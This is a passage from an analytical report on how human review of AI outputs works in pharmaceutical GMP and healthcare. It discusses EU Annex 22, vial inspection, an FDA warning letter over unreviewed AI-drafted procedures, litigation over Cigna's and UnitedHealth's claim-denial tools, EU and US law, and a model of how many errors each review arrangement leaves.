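The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). That number is a poor measure of opinion because the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* encouraged organisations to submit their members' comments together, so one comment might represent many companies.

The main dispute was over generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a later workshop, reports that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing it. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* lists measures beyond counts of right and wrong classifications. They include the relevance and coherence of an answer and the Brier score, which shows how closely a model's stated probabilities match what happens.

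Drapeau identifies four of the draft's controls that a language model would struggle to meet:

- **Independent test data:** a company cannot show that a model trained on much of the web has never seen its test cases.
- **Explanations:** a model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match how it reached the answer.
- **Confidence scores:** a language model can assign a high probability to a false statement, so it may not return "undecided" when it should.
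- **Change control:** a supplier that hosts the model can alter it without the manufacturer noticing.

These objections to applying the draft to language models are also good reasons to keep the exclusion. Drapeau proposes qualifying a specific person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, instead of validating the model alone, and reassessing the combination whenever any part of it changes. People vary too, and GMP deals with this by qualifying them for particular tasks. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes a similar comparison with visual inspection, where validation teams already deal with variable results.

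Drapeau compares this to a test of sterile filling in which operators carry out the whole process with a growth medium in place of the medicine. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because microbes in the medium multiply and reveal the failure, whereas a false sentence in an AI-written report goes undetected until someone recognises it. Drapeau acknowledges this and suggests testing whether reviewers can find specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

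The FDA has taken a different approach. According to Drapeau, its January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible for a defined use, rather than validating the model in general.

EMA held its workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. On the first day, experts discussed whether "guardrails", meaning technical limits on what an AI system can do or produce, could make generative AI safe enough for critical uses. EMA asked what human-in-the-loop oversight would still be necessary with guardrails, and whether any critical decisions exist for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

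EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics, including human oversight, to speakers from industry associations. The associations' members know the factories best, but they would also gain from looser rules. EMA also invited academics and other regulators. Drapeau says he reads the workshop as a sign that regulators are reconsidering the exclusion, but EMA has announced no such decision.

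The timetable has also slipped. In February, EMA expected the final document by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text, while EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. That meeting took place two weeks before the workshop, so a major change to the rules on generative AI could delay publication further. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a consultation draft.

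### Inspecting vials

Manufacturers of injectable medicines inspect filled vials for cracks, particles and wrong fill levels. Some use human inspectors, and others use automated systems. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) suggests that machine learning could help automated systems reject fewer good vials, for example by distinguishing a real defect from an optical effect in a thick liquid.

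They use a five-stage scale of autonomy from an ISPE guide, which corresponds roughly to the review models as follows:

| Stage | What the AI does | Review model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs alongside the process without affecting decisions | None, because no output takes effect |
| 2 | Supports a person who decides on every output | HITL |
| 3 | Carries out a step under a user's control and correction | HOTL, unless the user must approve each output |
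| 4 | Carries out a step and alerts users when something is outside the set range | HOTL, or hybrid if the flagged cases wait for a person |
| 5 | Carries out a step and corrects itself | Little or no human review |

Stockton and colleagues place AI inspection of vials at stage 4. Any other stage would be difficult because each vial must be inspected so quickly. On a line that fills 300 vials a minute, the system has a fifth of a second for each one, and requiring a person to approve every vial would greatly slow production.

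A person can still examine the doubtful vials, which would make the review hybrid. If the system marks 1% of a batch of 100,000 as undecided and the line moves those 1,000 vials to a separate tray, an inspector spending ten seconds on each would need just under three hours.

Wrongly rejecting a vial wastes one vial, but wrongly accepting one could give a patient an injection that contains glass particles or is no longer sterile because the vial was cracked. The company should therefore set the threshold so that the system rejects or sets aside doubtful vials.

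Staff can also inspect a sample of the accepted vials before certification but, as with drug safety reports, a small random sample will probably miss a rare defect. Running vials with known defects through the line gives a much better estimate of what the system misses, and staff can repeat this test whenever the lamp, camera or glass supplier changes.

Published evidence for AI inspection is still limited. Stockton and colleagues describe the expected benefit but give no detection rates, so a company has to rely on its own tests. It can test this task well because the defects are physical, experts can confirm them independently, and the company can compare the system with its inspectors on the same set of vials.

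### Sorting deviation reports

A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or an expected result, such as a freezer becoming too warm overnight. Staff report the deviation, and the quality team classifies its risk, which helps determine how thoroughly the company investigates.

In his Pharmaceutical Online column, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure in this work. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read each report, asked the person who filed it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and content for the plan to correct the problem. The quality team approved every classification, so the arrangement was human-in-the-loop.

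During a periodic review, Bhandari and the company compared the results by site. The tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk. It had been trained on reports from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site packaged medicines. When a report lacked words familiar from that training, such as "sterile", the tool gave a lower rating. Some of the deviations should have been rated high risk, but each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it.

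More careful approval of each report might not have solved the problem, because the evidence was in the pattern across reports. If 15% of deviations at comparable sites are high risk, a run of 20 reports with none rated high would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and a busy team could easily overlook it. For a run of 60, the chance is about 1 in 17,000. Packaging may be less risky than sterile production, so the pattern does not prove an error, but it is a good reason to reread the reports.

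There is time for HITL here because a person can read a report in minutes, and the classification usually only has to be ready before the QP certifies an affected batch. Missing a high-risk deviation can lead the company to investigate too little, leave the cause in place and make more batches with the same fault.

Bhandari's account is one consultant's story about an unnamed client and gives no figures, so it cannot show how often such tools fail. But the mechanism is believable, and several controls in the PIC/S draft address it directly. The draft lists geographical site as a possible subgroup for testing and would also require companies to monitor whether new inputs still match the intended use. After the failure, the client began to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone could use the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

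A company with such a tool needs a person to approve each classification and someone to regularly compare results across sites, products and months. This comparison is asynchronous HOTL. It cannot prevent the first wrong ratings, but in this case it revealed an error that approvers had missed every time.

### Drafting procedures: the FDA's letter to Purolea

Language models are well suited to drafting documents. Stockton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft a set of validation documents in minutes instead of weeks, leaving people to check and refine the requirements. They give no measurements and acknowledge that critical review takes time. The work is rarely urgent, and a procedure can wait several days for approval, so the delay from HITL review matters little. A missed error can be serious, because staff may repeat it in every batch they make.

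The clearest real case is Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including two labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the site from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the agency sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* describes the letter as apparently the first to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing.

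Purolea used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance with GMP. The agency cited an existing regulation on the duties of the quality unit.

The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, the work that shows a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it.

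An omission like this is hard to catch by reading a draft. A reviewer can check a stated temperature limit against the product's specification, but to notice a missing requirement, the reviewer has to know the rules or work from an independent list of them. A signature from someone who had never heard of process validation would have met the causal definition of HITL without correcting the omission.

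Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The FDA required that, if the company resumed production and used AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This makes HITL review mandatory for every output, which is stricter than the draft Annex 22, under which some well-tested models could act without approval of each output. But the FDA set this condition for one company with serious failings, so it does not show that the FDA would demand the same for an established inspection system.

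The agency also told Purolea to do the following:

- explain how it would verify the quality of products still on the market
- notify the agency before making drugs again
- correct all the deficiencies if it resumed

The agency advised the company that, if it resumed, it should have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation and check the corrections before trying to resolve its compliance status with the FDA. The company had 15 working days to respond to the letter.

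The company's problems went beyond AI. The investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. Quality Digest argues that the AI failure resulted from the lack of a working quality unit. James Boiani, a lawyer quoted by BioSpace, calls the letter a traditional enforcement action but notes that this time the company had replaced people with software.

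## Who answers for a wrong decision under each model

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review puts a person's name on every decision, as the Qualified Person's certificate does for a batch of medicine. Naming a person does not settle whether they should answer for a mistake, and public disputes over US health insurance have raised that question. Many states require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Since 2023, journalists, patients' lawyers and federal inspectors have examined what some of those reviews involved.

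### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna that compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness. PxDx is a sorting program, not a model trained on data. Cigna says it automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Claims that do not match go to a company doctor, who signs the denial. In causal terms, this is hybrid review, with automatic payment for some claims and HITL for the denials.

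Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors.

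Cigna denied Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. The doctor who signed the letter had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then read his medical record and judged the test necessary, seven months after van Terheyden had taken it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

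Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. In its formal answer to a California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports the company's argument that three of the plaintiffs had not received their denials through PxDx.

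The California plaintiffs say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News reports that the judge found the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, through a process in which a medical director "pushes the button". He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

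At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would break the law, so the order is not a finding against Cigna. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million members. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026), by lawyers for the two sides, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a second PxDx class action in Connecticut.

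### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a predictive tool that its subsidiary naviHealth built for care after a hospital stay. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

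The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The company responds that the tool only helps to plan care. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's), a spokesperson calls it a guide for providers and families and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims depend on a promise of human review. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The claims for breach of contract and bad faith remain because UnitedHealth stated in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

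In the same order, the court required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The court did not decide whether the tool made coverage decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set the current timetable in May. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

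The two sides also dispute how to measure damages. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say one possible measure is the amount members overpaid for their insurance. On that theory, members who paid for physician decisions they did not get could have lost money even if the denials were medically correct.

#### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that many reports give for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The figure cannot serve as an error rate for the tool, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and the second reviewer may see documents that the first did not.

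The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) provides better evidence in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Inspectors examined requests for skilled nursing facility admission that 19 private Medicare insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of them. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17 on appeal and upheld about one, and nobody appealed the other 82.

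NaviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to a facility. HHS OIG found that it denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* presents this as a finding about companies that used the nH Predict algorithm. The inspectors' published summary is about naviHealth as a contractor and does not assess nH Predict. The requests were also for admission, whereas nH Predict predicts how long a patient will need care.

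| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors spent 1.2 seconds per denial | Internal documents that reporters saw | Reported; Cigna disputes the account |
| PxDx breached Cigna's duty to its members | Lawsuit | Undecided |
| nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions | Lawsuit | Undecided; UnitedHealth denies it |
| nH Predict has a 90% error rate | Lawsuit | Allegation drawn from appeals |
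| Insurers reversed 97% of appealed naviHealth denials | Federal inspectors | Official finding, but not about nH Predict |

### What a signature leaves out

If the former doctors' account is right, PxDx denials still counted as HITL and the doctors may have had the formal power to refuse, but they lacked the time to read a file and the information to judge it. Two of them said the claims did not even show the patient's race or gender. Baum and Laux argue more generally that a person in the right causal position also needs capacity, information and authority.

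The UnitedHealth allegations are more about authority. The news site STAT reported that managers set a target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Managers may have applied the target to an average across patients, but an employee who risks discipline for missing it has little power to disagree with the projection, even with the full medical record and plenty of time. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation and discipline records for its post-acute care coordinators, which could show how the target worked in practice.

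Incentives can weaken a review too. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo and colleagues cite several conditions for effective oversight, one of which is that the reviewer's intentions match the purpose of the oversight. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow.

California has tried to write these requirements into law with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Because the law covers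 any "algorithm, or other software tool", an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not AI.

SB 1120 therefore requires more than a signature, but it sets no minimum time for a review, and regulators would have to inspect an insurer's records to learn whether its doctors read the files. Federal law also largely displaces state rules like this one for private Medicare plans such as Lokken's. Medicare's own rules follow a similar principle. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a 2024 federal rule against using AI as the sole basis for a denial, and a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps review requests for certain treatments but licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot's denial rates are nevertheless inappropriately high and has sued for the pilot's records.

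### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

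Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a hospital could meet it with well-run human-on-the-loop (HOTL) review and fail to meet it with perfunctory human-in-the-loop (HITL) review.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, which include many medical devices.

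Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents, but the organisation must then usually let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for health data. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring HITL.

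An organisation can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 by adding a person to the process. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that a nominal human in the loop may deprive people of the GDPR's protection while adding little of value. They overstate the loss by including the right of access, since people can still ask for their personal data after a decision involving a human. People may, however, lose the right to an explanation of the system's logic and the right to demand a fresh human decision.

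European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a medical risk score might count as an automated decision if doctors almost always follow it, even though a doctor signs off. The case concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to clinical work.

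### When human review takes software out of device regulation

In the United States, the presence of a clinician can determine whether the FDA regulates a program as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
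- It supports a health professional's decisions, not a patient's.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

Suppose a program reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic. The program may be exempt from FDA authorisation if it shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind the recommendation and the doctor writes the prescription. If the company lets the program issue the prescription itself, no professional reviews the basis for the recommendation, and the exemption no longer applies. The company would probably need authorisation, even though the program's recommendations have not changed.

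In January 2026, the FDA made the exemption easier to use by revising its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, the FDA generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device and expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

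This exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, even if they never do. A busy doctor may accept a single confident recommendation without checking it. The CORA experiment suggested that showing sources may not fully prevent this.

| Rule | If a clinician makes the decision | If the output takes effect by itself |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually outside the article, if the review is real | Needs an exception and safeguards |
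| US decision-support exemption | May be exempt | Not exempt |
| US rules for image analysis | Medical device | Medical device |
| AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk systems | Effective oversight required | Effective oversight required |

A company thus has a commercial reason to describe its product as HITL, regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. This reason is weaker for mammography or skin cancer software in the United States, because software that analyses images is a device with or without human review.

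### Who is exposed under each model

A patient harmed by a wrong result can usually bring a claim against up to three parties. A clinician is negligent if their care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided. An employer is often liable for its clinicians' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example by allowing too little time for reviews. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. The details vary by country, and courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the comparison below shows who is likely to face a claim rather than settled law.

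| Model | Clinician | Employer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITL | Most exposed, having approved the result | Answers for staff and for their workload | Can argue that the clinician should have caught the error |
| HOTL | Exposed mainly for ignoring a warning or supervising badly | Exposed for the decision to release results and for weak monitoring | More exposed, with no reviewer between the product and the patient |
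| Hybrid | Exposed for the cases routed to review | Exposed for the threshold and the sampling plan | More exposed for the cases released automatically |

If the software misses a small tumour on an X-ray reviewed under HITL, the patient can point to the radiologist who signed the report. If a hybrid system released the report automatically, the complaint would be against the committee that set the threshold, the hospital that adopted it, or the company whose software produced the score. To prove such a claim, the patient would need validation results and audit records that only those organisations hold.

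The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups had already criticised the proposal for leaving claimants with a heavy burden of proof, and that its exclusion of systems with a human role encouraged companies to claim that their systems had one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can ease the burden of proof in complex cases.

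#### What mock jurors think of radiologists and AI

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects the blame a radiologist receives. More than 1,300 US adults read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but in some there was no AI, in others the AI also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI found it and the radiologist disagreed.

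When the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when both had missed it. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Radiologists did not clearly fare better when the AI made the same mistake than when there was no AI. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist, which makes sense because dismissing an alarm is easier to excuse if half of all alarms are false.

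In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than one who read it only once, with the result on display. Reading the scan first therefore seems to offer some legal protection, although the clinical experiments have not established that it helps reviewers catch more AI errors.

These results could push radiologists towards following every alert. If a PRAIM radiologist dismissed a safety-net alert and the woman turned out to have cancer, her lawyer could show that the software had marked the spot. But recalling every woman with an alert to avoid lawsuits would harm many healthy women. The experiments are limited because participants read short descriptions and judged alone, without the expert witnesses, judge's instructions and jury deliberation of a real trial.

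#### Manufacturers that accept liability

When an AI system produces a result autonomously, there may be no clinician to blame, and some manufacturers have taken on the liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinopathy system IDx-DR, says it accepts liability for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has called for this approach since 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis. Doctronic has also taken out malpractice insurance for its AI.

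A manufacturer that accepts liability has a reason to limit the product to patients for whom it has good evidence. But a patient with a missed diagnosis may still not be compensated, because the company could argue that a miss within the error rate known to regulators is not a defect. A clinic would need to check whether the contract covers every wrong result or only failures of the system. The clinic remains responsible for its own part, such as taking usable photographs and referring patients who test positive.

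### The argument that a powerless reviewer absorbs the blame

Legal scholars have questioned whether adding a person makes a system accountable at all. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to supply the judgement an algorithm lacks and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Combined systems have their own problems, such as poor handovers and automation bias, and adding a person can set up both the person and the system to fail.

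Chiodo and colleagues add that a reviewer's exposure to blame may have little to do with what they can change. In the arrangement they call "trivial monitoring", the reviewer can only let the process continue or stop it. Because the role is passive, fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to halt the process become serious risks. When an error gets through, an investigator sees that the reviewer failed to stop it. The real cause may have been an unrealistic workload or a confusing screen, but the reviewer becomes the scapegoat and the organisation keeps the faulty system.

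Responsibility remains hard to assign even when the reviewer has more influence. If a physician and an AI system exchange questions and answers throughout a diagnosis, each exchange reveals something about how they reached the result but makes it harder to say whose contribution caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it as unavoidable.

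Combining human and AI judgment may also reduce accuracy. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI outperformed people. Wilson and colleagues also quote the policy scholar Ben Green, who argues that rules on human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

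### The reply: patients need someone to question

Crootof and colleagues list several reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, including justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and providing accountability. A patient who has lost coverage or received a late cancer diagnosis may want someone who can explain what happened, listen to an objection and change the outcome. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it cannot lose a licence, give evidence under oath about what it considered, or apologise on the organisation's behalf.

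A named clinician also gives the patient a practical route to compensation. Malpractice law is familiar, doctors usually carry insurance, and the patient can ask an expert whether a competent colleague would have acted differently. To sue over the software alone, the patient may have to show how the manufacturer's secret model produced a particular output. In the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases, claims based on the insurers' promise that a clinician would decide survived an early attempt to dismiss them. Without that promise, those claims would have been much harder to bring.

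This is a good argument for naming someone, but not for naming the reviewer with the least power. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's name, which did little to help him. He got his money back because an outside doctor had his medical record, enough time to read it and the authority to overrule Cigna. A hospital that releases results automatically could offer the same recourse by naming a senior clinician who will explain a disputed result, re-examine the original image and correct the record. The hospital or the manufacturer could still pay for the harm, so the clinician who helps the patient does not have to take the blame for a decision someone else designed.

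## How the cases differ and how to choose a model

A hospital or manufacturer that knows who would answer for a mistake still has to decide how many outputs a person should check before they take effect. The organisations in the earlier sections chose very differently:

| Setting | Review model | Time available | Can someone reverse an error? | How errors come to light | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
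| Breast screening (MASAI) | HITL for results; AI sets the number of readers | Days | Only by treating the cancer later | Interval cancers, over about two years | Radiologists and their employer |
| Routine blood tests | Hybrid | Minutes to hours | Usually, by repeating the test | Control samples and surprising results | Laboratory director |
| Diabetic retinopathy (IDx-DR) | Hybrid | One clinic visit | Partly, at the next screening | Later screening or loss of sight | Manufacturer for the result, clinic for photographs and referral |
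| Skin lesions (DERM, without a second read) | Hybrid | Days | Partly, but the cancer may have grown | Samples and returning patients | Hospital and manufacturer |
| Prescription renewals (Utah, phase 1) | HITL | Days | The patient can stop the drug, but harm may remain | Physicians' reviews and patients' reports | Physicians and Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance |
| Translated drug safety reports | HITL | Days | Yes, unless it delays a warning | Translators' corrections | The company that sells the medicine |
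| Duplicate drug safety reports | HOTL at most | Very little, at 8,000 reports a day | Yes | Analysts' case reviews and planned audits | The regulator |
| Vial inspection | HOTL or hybrid | A fraction of a second per vial | Yes, until batch release | Vials with known defects | Manufacturer and Qualified Person |
| Deviation reports | HITL | Days | Yes, until batch release | Comparison between sites | Quality team |
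| Insurance claims (PxDx) | Hybrid, with HITL for denials | Weeks, after treatment | Yes, on appeal | Appeals, which few patients make | Disputed in court |

### Why some settings release results unread

The AI's error rate does not explain these choices. When DERM rules out melanoma, it is wrong about 200 times in 100,000. The ordinary mammograms that AI rated lowest risk contained about 13 to 23 known cancers per 100,000, yet screening programmes still have a radiologist read them. Some cancers in those mammograms may have gone unnoticed, so the figures are not fully comparable, but the gap is roughly tenfold.

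The seriousness of an error does not explain them either. A mistranslated report usually does less harm than a missed melanoma, but people check every translation and not every benign skin result.

Two other conditions fit the cases better. The first is that mistakes are easy to correct. A doctor can repeat a blood test, an analyst can restore a report that software wrongly marked as a duplicate, and a factory can pull a vial before the batch leaves. The second is that specialists are scarce and waiting for one can harm patients, as with diabetic retinopathy and suspected skin cancer.

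Breast screening is also short of specialists, but it started with two readers per image. A programme can remove one reader, saving almost half of the readings, and still have a person look at every mammogram. A service that starts with one reader can save that much only by leaving some cases unread by a person.

The type of result the software releases automatically also matters. In clinics, it is usually the reassuring one, because most results are normal and reading them takes up most of the time. Errors in these results are also the hardest to find. By Cigna's account, PxDx also automates the good news for patients by approving payment, but wrong payments cost Cigna money, so it has a strong incentive to look for them. A hospital has no similar incentive to look for patients it has wrongly cleared unless it creates one.

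These explanations are tentative because ten cases are too few to separate one cause from another. History also played a part, since laboratories had written release rules long before anyone applied machine learning to the task.

### How many errors each arrangement leaves

Suppose an AI system handles *N* cases and is wrong in a share *e* of them. If a person reviews every case and catches a share *c* of the errors, *Ne*(1 − *c*) errors remain. The reviewer also replaces a share *w* of the correct outputs with wrong ones, which adds *N*(1 − *e*)*w* errors. The total after full review is therefore:

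*N* [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*]

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses AI on 10,000 cases and the AI gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly override 0.5% of the correct outputs. The AI makes 200 errors, of which reviewers miss 80. They also wrongly override 49 of the 9,800 correct outputs, which leaves 129 errors in total.

Suppose the hospital instead sends reviewers only the 2,000 cases that a risk score ranks as most doubtful, which contain 160 of the 200 errors. Reviewers miss 64 of those errors and wrongly change about 9 correct outputs. The other 40 errors are in cases that nobody reviews, so about 113 errors remain in total, with a fifth of the reviews.

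| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | AI errors left | Errors that reviewers add | Total | Total if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Full review | 10,000 | 80 | 49 | 129 | 80 |
| Review of the most doubtful fifth | 2,000 | 104 | 9 | 113 | 104 |
| Review of a random fifth | 2,000 | 176 | 10 | 186 | 176 |

Full review does worse than routing here because of the other 8,000 cases, which contain 40 errors and 7,960 correct outputs. Reviewers who read them all would correct 24 errors but create about 40 new ones. If reviewers never made a correct output wrong, full review would leave 80 errors, compared with 104 for routing.

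More generally, reviewing a group of cases reduces errors only if the AI's error rate in that group is above *w*/(*w* + *c*), which is about 0.8% with these figures. The AI's error rate is 8% in the doubtful cases and 0.5% in the rest, so only the doubtful cases are worth reviewing.

The same limit applies when the AI improves. If its overall error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, it would make 50 errors without review, while full review by the same people would leave about 70. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding form of oversight, in which people correct the AI's errors and leave its sound outputs alone, ideally so that the two together outperform either alone. If reviewers' catch and override rates stay fixed, review no longer improves on the AI alone once the AI makes few enough errors.

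Routing needs a score that identifies likely errors. A random fifth of the cases would contain only 40 of the 200 errors, and the hospital would be left with 186 errors after review. To match full review in this example, the score has to place at least 134 of the 200 errors, about two-thirds, in the fifth that people review.

The result is also sensitive to *w*, the rate at which reviewers override correct outputs, which few organisations have measured. Routing leaves fewer errors than full review only if *w* is above about 0.3%. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly override about three outputs in a test with 1,000 correct ones. The 95% confidence interval around three in 1,000 runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%, so the hospital could not tell which arrangement was better. It would need a test with several thousand cases.

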